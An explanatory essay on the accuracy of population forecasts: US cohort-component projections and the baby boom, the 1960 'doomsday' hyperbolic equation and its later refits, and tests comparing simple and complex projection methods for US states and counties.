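Kiser's *The Outlook for Population* (1935) reviewed a government chapter on the United States, written with the help of Warren Thompson, Whelpton's colleague at the Scripps Foundation. At 1930 death rates, the country needed about 360 children under five for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 to replace its population. Cities had fewer and rural areas had more, and in 1932 the shortfall and the surplus roughly cancelled out. The population was still growing by about 800,000 a year, but the number of old people was rising fast, so deaths would soon increase. The chapter concluded that a stationary population was "approaching rapidly". Extending the population total alone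 could not have supported that conclusion, which followed correctly from the birth rates of the time.

### Thompson and Whelpton's projections

Thompson and Whelpton published sets of national projections in 1934, 1937 and 1943. They had good reason to assume low birth rates, since the number of children under five per 1,000 women aged 16 to 44 had fallen from 976 in 1800 to 407 in 1930 and an estimated 350 in 1934. But Kiser's review mentioned a slight rise in the birth rate in 1934, perhaps because couples who had put off marrying in the Depression were now marrying.

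Kiser (1944), in *Estimates of the Future Population of the United States*, describes how the forecasters chose the rates for the 1943 set. They set future birth rates by judgment, having decided against extending past rates with a formula. They chose the highest and lowest rates that seemed likely for women of each age in the year 2000, put a medium assumption about halfway between, and joined 1940 to 2000 with a smooth curve. They did the same for death rates, using a logistic as the joining curve for their high-mortality assumption.

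Thompson and Whelpton projected that, with medium birth and death rates and no immigration, the US population would peak at 161.4 million in 1985 and fall to 159.4 million by 2000. Their most extreme combinations of assumptions gave 129.1 and 198.7 million for 2000. They insisted that these were projections and not predictions, though Kiser thought they had given the medium series an "implicit blessing".

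He also noted the main objection to their work, which was that their frequent revisions suggested current conditions influenced them too much. They had raised the medium figure for 1980 from 153.0 million in the 1937 set to 160.9 million in the 1943 set. He wrote that a long-range projection based on short-range observations loses predictive value, but he considered the criticism minor because the slowing of growth looked the same in every revision.

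### The baby boom

The 1943 projections, prepared in late 1942, were out of date by April 1945. Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel (1947), in *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975*, reported that the population was then about 139.3 million, 1.5 million above the highest series. Young children accounted for most of the gap, with 13.1 million under five against 12.0 million in the highest series. The lowest and highest projected totals for that date had differed by only 420,000.

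Whelpton and colleagues updated the starting population but decided that the long-run assumptions about births and deaths needed only minor changes. According to Campbell, in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States*, their medium assumption was that birth rates at every age would resume their long decline after the wartime upturn. Instead the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at a given year's birth rates, reached 3.68 in 1957. *Baby Boom, Post–World War II* puts the low before the boom at 2.15.

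Even the high series projected 18% too few births for 1945–49 and 27% too few for 1950–54. The projections for 1970 ranged from 152 to 177 million people, and Campbell expected the population to reach 177 million in June 1959. Four projections that the Social Security Administration prepared in 1946 were also too low, and the actual population had passed all of them by 1950 (The Society Pages, 2025).

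Suppose that in the worked example each adult leaves 1.5 children instead of 0.9 after the first 25 years, roughly the proportion by which American fertility rose. After 50 years the country has 176 young people instead of 106 and a total of 376 people, so the original projection of 306 is 19% too low. Both older groups are exactly as projected, because everyone in them was born before fertility changed.

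### Errors at the same dates

Campbell gives the errors of Whelpton's 1927 projection, and the later sets can be compared with the censuses. The last column gives the error of Pearl and Reed's 1920 curve for the same year.

| Cohort-component projection | Year | Its error | Error of the 1920 logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whelpton, 1927 | 1930 | +0.5% | −0.3% |
| Whelpton, 1927 | 1940 | +4.6% | +3.7% |
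| Whelpton, 1927 | 1950 | about 0.5% | −1.8% |
| Whelpton, 1927 | 1955 | −4.3% | about −7% |
| 1937 set, medium | 1980 | −32% | −23% |
| 1943 set, medium | 1980 | −29% | −23% |
| 1943 set, medium | 2000 | −43% | −34% |
| 1947 set, lowest to highest | 1970 | −25% to −13% | −17% |

Up to 1950 the two methods were about equally accurate, although Whelpton had 17 more years of information. His near-perfect result for 1950 was luck, because he had foreseen neither the low birth rates of the 1930s nor the high ones after the war, and Campbell explains that the two errors cancelled out. The logistic was also too high in 1940 and close in 1950.

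For later dates, Pearl and Reed's curve was more accurate than the medium projections that demographers made 17 and 23 years after it. Part of the reason is that the totals Pearl and Reed fitted include past immigrants, while the 1943 medium series assumed no immigration. But adding 100,000 immigrants a year raises that series' figure for 2000 only from 159.4 to 166.6 million, which is still 41% too low. The larger reason is that Pearl and Reed's data ended in 1910, so the Depression could not affect their curve.

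When Pearl and colleagues included the 1930s in their fit, they projected 166.3 million people for 1980, close to the 160.9 million in Thompson and Whelpton's medium series. The census counted 226.5 million. Both methods had carried forward the low fertility of their time, the logistic curve through the population total and the cohort-component projection through the birth rates that Thompson and Whelpton thought reasonable. Somebody comparing the two in 1943 might have taken the agreement between such different methods as a sign that both were right. Averaging them would not have helped, because their errors had the same cause, just as the COVID-19 ensemble could not correct an error that most of its members shared.

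### What each method could learn from its miss

George Udny Yule, the British statistician who revived interest in Verhulst's work, pointed out that the percentage growth rate on a simple logistic curve must fall from the start. The American population grew by about 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and 18.5% in the 1950s, which no single logistic can reproduce. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, Davis concluded that the curve's most basic assumption had become untenable.

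But the miss did not show what had changed. A forecaster who keeps the logistic can only refit it, and the ceiling changes with the new data. Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data* fits a version of the curve to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 443 million, more than double Pearl and Reed's. That curve starts at 7.8 million people in 1790, about twice the actual count. Pearl's condition about altered circumstances makes the problem worse, because a forecaster can always attribute a miss to changed circumstances, but only after the miss has happened.

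Demographers could trace their miss to one input, the birth rates, and look for what was wrong with it. According to Campbell, they found that they had been extending annual birth rates, which depend heavily on when women have children as well as on how many they have. If 100 women turn 25 every year and each has one child at that age, there are 100 births a year. If the women who turn 25 over the next five years all wait until the sixth year, births fall to zero for five years and then jump to 600, the 500 delayed births plus the usual 100, though every woman still has exactly one child.

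The United States had a milder version of this, as many women postponed marriage and children during the Depression and the war and had them afterwards. Younger women meanwhile began marrying earlier. Davis reports that 51% of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940 and 70% in 1959. Annual birth rates in the 1930s therefore understated the eventual size of families, and those in the 1950s overstated it.

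Whelpton responded by following the women born in each year through their childbearing years. Women born in 1906–10 who married and lived to middle age had averaged 2.4 births, and later groups had already passed that number. To estimate how many children younger wives would eventually have, the Scripps researchers and the University of Michigan interviewed a national sample of white wives in 1955. Most expected two to four children, and women starting families expected about three on average.

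The researchers projected from this that there would be 239 million Americans in 1980, with a range of 215 to 262 million. These figures include an allowance for people the census misses. Without it, the medium projection is about 231 million, 2% above the 1980 count. Over the same 25-year lead time, even the highest series of the 1947 set was 13% too low.

The three-child family did not last, though. The total fertility rate fell to 1.74 after the boom, and the same medium series was about 7% too high by 2000. For 2050 it gave 575 million people. The interviews had recorded what women wanted in 1955, but younger women later wanted something else. Demographers had extrapolated from the small families of the 1930s and then from the larger families of the 1950s.

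The Census Bureau's official projections show the same delay. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* finds that those made before 1960 were generally too low and those made from 1960 to 1970 too high, because expert judgment lagged several years behind changes in fertility. In 31 of 51 comparisons, extending the current growth rate would have predicted the national total more accurately than the Bureau did. This simple method was more accurate before 1955 and from 1966 to 1970, while the Bureau was more accurate from 1955 to 1966 and after 1970, when birth rates became steadier. Tests on states and counties provide many more outcomes for comparing simple and complex methods.

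For people already born, however, the cohort-component method was much more reliable. Campbell called it "virtually certain" that the number of Americans aged 18 to 21 would rise from 9 million in 1955 to about 16 million in 1975, because everyone who would be in that age group in 1975 was alive when he wrote. A college planning new buildings needed that number more than the national total, and a logistic curve for the total could not provide it.

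## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

A few years after the world's population passed the ceiling Pearl had forecast, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted an equation with no ceiling to two thousand years of population estimates. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) found that the equation reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, but the equation stayed within about 13% of the actual population for forty years.

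### A growth rate that rises with population

The equation starts where Pearl and Reed's did. A population's yearly increase is its size, *N*, multiplied by a growth rate, *a*, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Pearl and Reed assumed that *a* falls as a country fills up. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that it rises with population:

*a* = *a0* × *N*^(1/*k*)

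The constant *k* sets how strongly the growth rate depends on population. If *k* is 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate, and the yearly increase is *a0* × *N*².

It is easiest to see why this leads to infinity by following 1/*N* instead of *N*. When *N* increases by *a0* × *N*² a year, calculus shows that 1/*N* falls by *a0* a year, whatever the size of the population. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, *t0*. On that date 1/*N* is zero, so *N* is infinite. The solution is *N* = 1 / (*a0* × (*t0* − *t*)), and for other values of *k* it is

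*N* = *K* / (*t0* − *t*)^*k*,

where *K* is another constant.

This is hyperbolic growth. When *k* = 1, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. If 200 years remain, the next doubling takes 100 years, the one after that 50, then 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 200 years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes the same time.

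### Fitting two thousand years of estimates

The Illinois team found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted all three constants to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The typical error of the fit was 7%. The team put the uncertainty in the final date at 5.5 years either way, so the fit could not identify a particular day. The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes the exact day as a joke. On this curve the population is 0.9 billion in late 1826, 1.9 billion in late 1926, 3.7 billion in late 1976, 7.4 billion in late 2001 and 14.7 billion by May 2014.

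Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was robust. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They had to extend the data by only 4%, so they expected to be right to within about ten years. But the 4% refers to calendar time, and the equation required the population to double more often in those last 69 years than in the two thousand years before.

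Like the White House's cubic fit, the equation gives implausible results when run backwards. It puts the population at one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The team noticed this and replied that the equation assumes people who can communicate, so it should not hold in the distant past.

Later estimates also weaken the fit for early dates. The formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) cites an estimate of 300 million. The formula does much better for recent centuries, giving 0.50 billion for 1650 and 1.07 billion for 1850, compared with 0.5 and 1.13 billion in Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997).

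### Cooperation as the reason for the curve

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and a logistic curve describes it well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. They pictured humanity as a single player in a game against nature. In their view, a larger population can form a stronger coalition, which better protects its members from hazards and improves their living conditions, so the growth rate rises.

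This is a reason for the shape, but it doesn't make the equation a mechanistic model. The equation merges births and deaths into one rate that depends only on the number of people. It has no term for cooperation, communication or technology, so a forecaster who learned that any of these had changed would have nothing to adjust. Nor can anybody measure *a0* separately from the population counts, the way doctors can measure how long a patient stays infectious.

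The fit also contradicted the team's assumption that the growth rate would depend only weakly on population. That assumption required 1/*k* to be small, but the fitted value was 1.01, so the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population. Smith and Moore ask students to check this in a teaching page for the Mathematical Association of America. The Illinois team kept its explanation anyway, and remarked that the formula was an adequate empirical summary even without it. In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, Fowler (1983) likewise looked for a mathematical basis for a pattern he had already found in the data, that growth depends on the square of the population.

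Pearl and Reed had a sensible reason for the opposite assumption, that the growth rate falls as population rises. In both models, the reasoning determined only whether the growth rate would rise or fall with population, and everything else came from fitting past counts. The doomsday equation is therefore better classed as a curve fit with an explanation.

### The curve against the actual population

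The table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions, and with a simple baseline that keeps growing at the curve's 1960 rate of about 1.5% a year.

| Year | Doomsday curve | Constant 1.5% growth | Actual | Error of the doomsday curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | about 4.0 | −10% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 | −7% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | about 0 |
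| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2020 | 27 | 6.8 | 7.8 | +240% |
| 2023 | 47 | 7.1 | 8.1 | +480% |

Up to 2000 the doomsday curve did better than the baseline, although only slightly in 1975 and 2000. After 2000 it was useless, while the baseline was 13% too low in 2020. For 12 November 2026, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land. Pearl and Reed's American curve also stayed close for about forty years before it failed.

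### The objections and the reply

*Science* published the article and, in 1961, two batches of letters about it. Umpleby lists the letters and the rest of the exchange in *Papers on World Population*. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), critics objected to the exotic prediction, the lack of a model behind it and the equation's "suspicious simplicity".

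Anyone who considered birth rates could have seen that the curve was certain to fail by the early 2020s, and very likely to fail by the early 2000s. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it passes 4% a year in 2002 and 20% in 2022. Even the fastest-growing countries of the 20th century rarely added more than about 4% a year through births. If women of childbearing age make up a fifth or a quarter of the population, each would need to have a baby every year to keep growth near 20%. A forecaster using a cohort-component projection would not make this mistake, because they have to enter a birth rate for each age group and would notice an impossible one.

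The Illinois team replied in 1962 with an article called "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Their 1960 article had contained both. Its subtitle made infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, which is a projection. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation as a warning. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. But the 1960 article also made forecasts, stating that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expressing considerable confidence that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

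As a projection, the equation is hard to fault, because it assumed that growth would continue as before and growth did not. But that condition is almost the same statement as the result. It can fail only when the curve fails, so no outcome could count against the equation, and reading it this way gives a planner nothing to use. IHME's condition of full social distancing, by contrast, could be checked in each state separately from the forecast's result.

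### Ahead of schedule

For a long time, population growth seemed to favour the equation. When James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, the population was about 10% above the curve. Umpleby's 1987 letter to the journal was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The world reached 5 billion people that July, about two years earlier than the equation predicted. Meanwhile, demographers' projections of the American population from the 1930s and 1940s had fallen far short. In 1990 Umpleby called the dispute a scientific revolution in demography, with the natural scientists' emphasis on communication as the new theory.

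The population's growth rate fell behind the curve's before the total did. By the counts in the table, the population grew by about 1.9% a year from 1960 to 1975, faster than the curve's 1.7%. It grew no faster from 1975 to 1987, when the curve required an average of 2.2%, and from 1987 to 2000 it grew by 1.5% a year when the curve required 3%. The total was still ahead in 1987 only because of its earlier lead, which was gone by the mid-1990s. The world reached 6 billion in 1999, three years after the curve, and 8 billion in 2022, nineteen years after it.

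Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, wrote that the population was passing 4 billion and would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at its present rate of increase. That is about 1.8% a year, already below the 2.0% implied by the 1960 equation, whose growth rate rises every year. Keeping the 1.8% rate constant gives 6.1 billion for 2000, which matches the actual figure, and about 8.7 billion for 2020, which is 12% too high.

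Moffett (1994) described how the growth rate had reached a record and then dropped, while population momentum in poorer countries kept total numbers rising. He expected about 6 billion people by the turn of the century. The curve matched the actual population when he wrote, but it projected 6.9 billion by then. According to Discover, the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and his colleagues concluded in 1997 that the population would probably never double again, whereas the curve projected another doubling within 15 years.

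### Why growth slowed

After the Second World War, antibiotics, vaccines and clean water cut death rates in poorer countries while birth rates stayed high, so the population grew faster than the curve. Birth rates then fell too, from an average of about five children per woman in 1960 to a little over two today. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

The doomsday equation could not represent the slowdown in population growth, because its growth rate depends on population alone and can only go up. Its central idea, that technology would keep pace with population, held up well, as food production kept up with a population that nearly tripled. But its unstated assumption that people who could support more children would have them was wrong. As incomes rose and more girls went to school, parents chose smaller families. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population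 crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, also suggest rising education as a possible reason for the slowdown, which they date to about 1970.

Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated in 1960 that keeping the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would need deliberate control. In most countries, the birth rate fell that far without a tax on third children. As with the baby boom, a cohort-component projection would have been right only if someone had forecast the birth rate correctly.

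### Refitting the hyperbola

When the data moved away from the curve, physicists refitted it and got a later date. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity, the moment of infinite population, at 2052, give or take 10 years, a range that does not overlap with the original one. Yakovenko points out that they had also tried fixed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found that each could fit the data up to 2000, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A later date and a larger exponent can offset each other, so a good fit does not determine the date, much as a good logistic fit does not determine the ceiling.

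Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against time, since a hyperbola then becomes a straight line heading for zero. He found three patterns of growth before the recent slowdown:

- Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and very slow, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years.
- From then until about 1700 it accelerated gently.
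- From 1700 to 2000 it was close to hyperbolic, with the singularity in 2030.

He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, citing a nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. On this account, the 1960 article was right about the shape of the curve and nearly right about the date, but wrong to fit one curve to two thousand years of data.

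Researchers disagree about when the hyperbolic pattern ended. Yakovenko says about 2000, Zaccone and Trachenko say about 1970, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the change to the last six decades. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure and which hyperbola they use. The growth rate stopped rising around 1970, but total population did not fall below the 1960 curve until the mid-1990s. Yakovenko's date depends on a correction he adds to keep the population from becoming infinite. Without it, his constants give 8.5 billion people for 2000, 40% too many, so the correction affects his fit well before 2000.

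Yakovenko divides by the square root of (years left until 2030)² + 32², instead of by the years left alone. The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, but near that date it keeps the divisor from reaching zero. The corrected curve gives 8.04 billion for 2023, against an actual 8.06 billion. It peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The formula produces the decline without using any information about births. Time enters it mainly as the squared distance from 2030, so the fall has to mirror the rise, as deaths did on IHME's bell curve. The population has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it passed the curve's maximum of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025, more than four years before the supposed peak. Yakovenko says the peak could come a decade or two after 2030, but a later peak would have to be higher than his curve allows.

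Zaccone and Trachenko use a more general equation, in which a constant, *K*, is positive when growth feeds on itself and negative when it slows. The doomsday formula is an approximation of this equation for positive *K*. To match the data, they switch *K* from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. With the old value, the population becomes infinite as early as 2053. With the new one, it reaches 73.9 billion in 2260. If they also assume that the Earth can support at most 2 billion people, the population halves by 2064. The equation fits every past period because they can change *K* to match the data, but it cannot predict when *K* will change next.

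### Alexander on the loop that broke

In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributes hyperbolic growth to a loop in which more people make more discoveries, discoveries raise production, and higher production supports more people. He labels the post very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that the loop also explains the growth of the world economy, whose doubling time shrank for most of history and seemed to be heading for zero in the early 21st century, but stopped shrinking around 1960.

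On this reading, the loop broke when getting richer no longer led people to have more children. Alexander writes that the world lost its reliable way to "convert money into researchers". Factories and tractors could replace workers but could not invent anything. AI might restore the loop, because money could buy more AI systems, which would do more research and produce more money. Hyperbolic growth, which some AI forecasts also assume, could then resume until it hit another bottleneck.

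Alexander's loop is closer to a mechanism than the 1960 equation is, because researchers can test its links one at a time. The long-run evidence for it is mixed. He argues that total output fits a single hyperbola, whose path the Industrial Revolution did not change. But in Yakovenko's data, population growth became four times as fast around 1700, and by Alexander's account population and output had moved together until about then.

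Alexander's forecast for AI depends on whether money can speed up research without limit. In a reply to a reader, he doubted that tools that only help researchers would be enough. He wrote that if one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, a second one may not triple it.

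## Simple and complex projections for US states and counties

A world population forecast can be checked against only one outcome for each date, and a single outcome can mislead, as Whelpton's lucky figure for 1950 did. The United States has 50 states and more than 3,000 counties, so each census provides thousands of outcomes. A demographer can take the data available in 1970, forecast every state's population for 1980 by several methods, and score each method on 50 results. These results aren't independent, because a nationwide fall in births makes the forecasts for most states too high at once, so a fair test also needs several starting years, which demographers call launch years.

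### Eight techniques for states

In 1987 two economists, Beaumont and Isserman, objected that nobody had run a rigorous comparison of simple and complex methods, as *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* recounts. Smith (1992), in *Evaluating the forecast accuracy and bias of alternative population projections for states*, tried to supply one with his co-author Sincich. They tested eight techniques from four families:

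- Trend extrapolation extends the state's own total. They used a straight line, an exponential, and a time-series model (ARIMA) that predicts each year's change from the year before.
- Ratio extrapolation extends the state's share of the national population (shift-share) or of national growth (share of growth).
- For the cohort-component method, they used the Census Bureau's published projections.
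- Structural models forecast migration from forecasts of jobs. They used one from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and one from the National Planning Association.

Suppose a state grew from 1 million to 1.2 million people in a decade while the country grew from 200 million to 220 million. The country is projected to reach 241 million in ten years and 286 million in thirty. The table shows what the simple rules project for the state, including constant share, a rule that appears in later tests on counties.

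| Rule | What stays the same | After 10 years (millions) | After 30 years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | People added per decade | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Exponential | Percentage growth | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Share of growth | Share of national growth | 1.41 | 1.86 |
| Shift-share | Yearly change in share of the national population | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| Constant share | Share of the national population | 1.31 | 1.56 |

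Smith and Sincich made forecasts from five launch years between 1955 and 1980. The next table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) across states and launch years.

| Technique | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Exponential | 3.9% | 7.0% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| ARIMA | 3.3% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Shift-share | 3.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
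| Share of growth | 3.6% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Cohort-component (Census Bureau) | 3.7% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Structural (National Planning Association) | 4.3% | 6.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Structural (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | 4.0% | 6.5% | 9.1% | 12.8% |

Only the exponential method and, to a lesser extent, shift-share did worse than the others at long lead times, because each produced a few very large errors. Smith and Sincich tested whether the differences could be due to chance for each of 17 combinations of launch year and target year. They found a significant difference in only two, and in both a Census Bureau series did worse than a rival. With about 50 states in each test, they could have missed a modest difference, but the averages make a large one unlikely.

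The launch year affected accuracy more than the technique did. The linear rule's ten-year error was 8.3% for projections launched in 1970 and 4.4% for those launched in 1975. The exponential had the largest errors of any technique for projections launched in 1965 but smaller errors than most for those launched in 1970, so testing it from only one of those years would have been misleading.

Smith and Sincich concluded that birth, death and migration rates are as hard to forecast as the total population. Four Census Bureau series from 1955 used different assumptions, but their 15-year errors were all between 6.8% and 7.8%, so moderately better assumptions would hardly have reduced the average error. A structural model has a similar problem because it needs a forecast of jobs. Migration also causes the largest differences in growth between states, and it is the least steady of the three rates.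 The cohort-component method can calculate how many 20-year-olds a state will have if nobody moves, but it can't calculate from the age structure how many will leave.

### What makes a county hard to forecast

Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, applied the five rules in the first table to census counts for 2,482 counties whose boundaries had barely changed between 1900 and 2000. The linear rule's average error was 10.5% at ten years, 19.7% at twenty and 31.0% at thirty, well above the errors for states.

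He first varied how much past data the rules used. For 20-year forecasts, the linear rule missed by 20.7% with ten years of data, 19.4% with twenty and 19.8% with thirty. Averaging the three forecasts reduced the error to 18.8%. The amount of data made a large difference only for the exponential rule. For 30-year forecasts, its average error was 4,489% with ten years of data and 58% with twenty. If a county triples in size during a ten-year mining boom, the exponential rule projects that it will be 27 times as large thirty years later, and a few such counties can greatly increase the average error.

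A county's past growth had a larger effect. These are errors for 20-year forecasts from twenty years of data:

| County's past growth per decade | Linear | Exponential | Constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrank by more than 15% | 49% | 29% | 46% |
| Between −5% and 5% | 14% | 14% | 27% |
| Grew by 15% to 30% | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| Grew by more than 30% | 31% | 108% | 29% |

Extreme growth and decline tend to moderate, so forecasts were usually too low for shrinking counties and too high for growing ones, except under constant share. This is also why the best rule for rapidly shrinking counties differs from the best rule for rapidly growing ones. If a county falls from 10,000 people to 8,000 in a decade, the linear rule projects that no one will live there after another forty years, while the exponential rule projects about 3,300 people.

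Small counties were also harder to project. Linear projections had an error of 41% for counties with fewer than 2,500 people and 16% for those with more than 100,000. Whether forecasts were too high or too low overall depended mainly on the launch year, and nobody could have known the direction in advance. Ten-year forecasts from 1970 and 1990 were too low under all the techniques, and those from 1980 were too high.

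### Averages and tailored rules

Rayer also combined the rules by averaging all five forecasts for each county, by averaging the three left after dropping the highest and lowest, and by building a composite in which he chose the rule based on a county's past growth. The composite uses the exponential rule for shrinking counties, the linear rule for stable and moderately growing ones, and the constant-share rule for fast-growing ones.

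| Lead time | Linear alone | Average of five | Average of middle three | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| 20 years | 19.7% | 20.6% | 20.2% | 18.2% |
| 30 years | 31.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% | 27.6% |

Neither plain average beat the linear rule. Averaging was still useful, because a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which rule will do best, and dropping the extremes removed most of the error from runaway exponential projections. The composite did better, but Rayer had chosen its rules after seeing how they performed on the same counties, so part of its lead comes from hindsight. He was surprised that removing the worst rules for each type of county produced averages no more accurate than the average of the middle three. The rules he removed often missed in the opposite direction from the others, so their errors had been cancelling some of the others'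 errors, as in the COVID-19 ensembles.

Rayer then compared the averages with cohort-component projections that state demographers had made in the mid-1990s for the year 2000. Across 700 counties in ten states, the cohort-component projections had an error of 3.5%, and both averages had an error of 3.4%. The cohort-component projections were more accurate in Washington, where their error was 2.9% and that of the averages was about 4%, but less accurate in Pennsylvania, where the errors were 3.3% and about 2%. These projections looked only about five years ahead. Rayer could test longer projections for whole states, and in the one 25-year comparison the averages had errors of 7% to 8%, compared with 9% to 10% for the Census Bureau's projections. In a 1997 survey, however, 32 states used the cohort-component method for county totals and three used trend extrapolation.

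### The argument over the right test

In 1995 the journal *Mathematical Population Studies* devoted a special issue to whether simple models outperform complex ones, a question the demographer Andrei Rogers posed in the title of his opening essay. Smith (1997) replied in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models* that few demographers had claimed they do. A simple model costs much less, so it is the better choice if it forecasts as well as a complex one.

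Among studies that had compared forecasts of total population with outcomes, he counted six in which the more complex models were no more accurate and one in which they were more accurate. One of the six covered Great Britain, where logistic curves had predicted the censuses from 1931 to 1971 more reliably than projections from births and deaths, though the comparison involved few forecasts. Three studies had compared models that include causes, such as employment, with models that don't, and none found the causal models more accurate.

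The exception was Keyfitz's 1981 study, in which United Nations projections for countries beat exponential curves that extended the growth of 1950–55. Smith objected that Keyfitz had tested one simple rule from one launch year with only five years of data. He added that most of the gap closed when Keyfitz gave the exponential the growth rate projected for 1955–60. But a projected growth rate already contains some of the demographers' knowledge, so the simple rule no longer relied on past data alone, which weakens this second point.

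Others in the special issue thought total population was the wrong test. John Long of the Census Bureau agreed that accuracy alone could not justify complexity. But a school board needs to know the number of children, which a cohort-component projection provides. Long also forecast the numbers of people aged 15–19 and 60–64 by extending each group's growth in the year before the forecast began. The Bureau's projections had much smaller errors than this simple method.

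Smith thought Long had chosen a poor simple method. The people who will be 15–19 in ten years are now 5–9, so the recent growth of the 15–19 group comes from different people. He proposed using the Hamilton-Perry method, from 1962, which follows the same people from one census to the next. If a county had 1,000 people aged 20–24 in 1980 and 1,300 aged 30–34 in 1990, the ratio is 1.3. If it has 900 people aged 20–24 in 1990, the forecast for ages 30–34 in 2000 is 1,170. The ratio combines deaths and migration, so the forecaster needs only two censuses. The forecaster estimates the number of young children from the number of women of childbearing age.

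Smith also suspected that complex models were popular partly for reasons other than accuracy, since they make the analyst look well informed and provide "an imposing array of details behind which to hide" when a forecast fails.

### Forecasts by age

In 2003, Smith and Tayman published the test Long had asked for, *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age*. They first measured the errors of official projections in each age group, and the results support part of his argument. The Census Bureau's 1962 national projections for 1980 were 11% too high for the total population, 84% too high for children under five and 44% too high for ages 5–14, but within 5% for every older group. The Bureau had not foreseen the fall in births, so the error in the total understates the error for children and overstates it for adults.

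Ten-year state forecasts were least accurate for children under five, followed by people aged 25–34, who move the most. In the projections for 1990, the errors for these groups were 14.9% and 10.1%, compared with 3.2% for ages 55–64. In Florida's counties, forecasts for older people were also poor, because so many retirees move there.

Smith and Tayman then compared full cohort-component projections with Hamilton-Perry projections, which they scaled so that the populations of the age groups added up to totals from simple extrapolation. The table gives the average error over eight age groups.

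| Forecast | Full cohort-component | Hamilton-Perry |
|---|---|---|
| States, about 10 years, to 1990 | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| States, about 20 years, to 2000 | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| States, about 10 years, to 2000 | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Florida counties, about 10 years, to 1990 | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Florida counties, about 20 years, to 2000 | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Florida counties, about 10 years, to 2000 | 10.9% | 9.5% |

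Each method was more accurate in three rows. In the three where the full method was more accurate, its forecasters started from population estimates newer than the last census, which gave them a shorter lead time. On this evidence, a forecaster gains little by estimating separate birth, death and migration rates for each place. Hamilton-Perry still uses the most dependable part of the mechanism, that people age one year each year, and extrapolates the rest, so it isn't a pure curve fit.

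Wisconsin's current county projections use a modified Hamilton-Perry method, described in the state Department of Administration's *State, County and Minor Civil Division Population Projection Methodology*. *Population projections for U.S. counties by age, sex, and race*, a dataset that runs to 2100, uses ratios like Hamilton-Perry's in counties that are likely to shrink. In growing counties, it instead adds a fixed number of people to each group, which avoids runaway growth.

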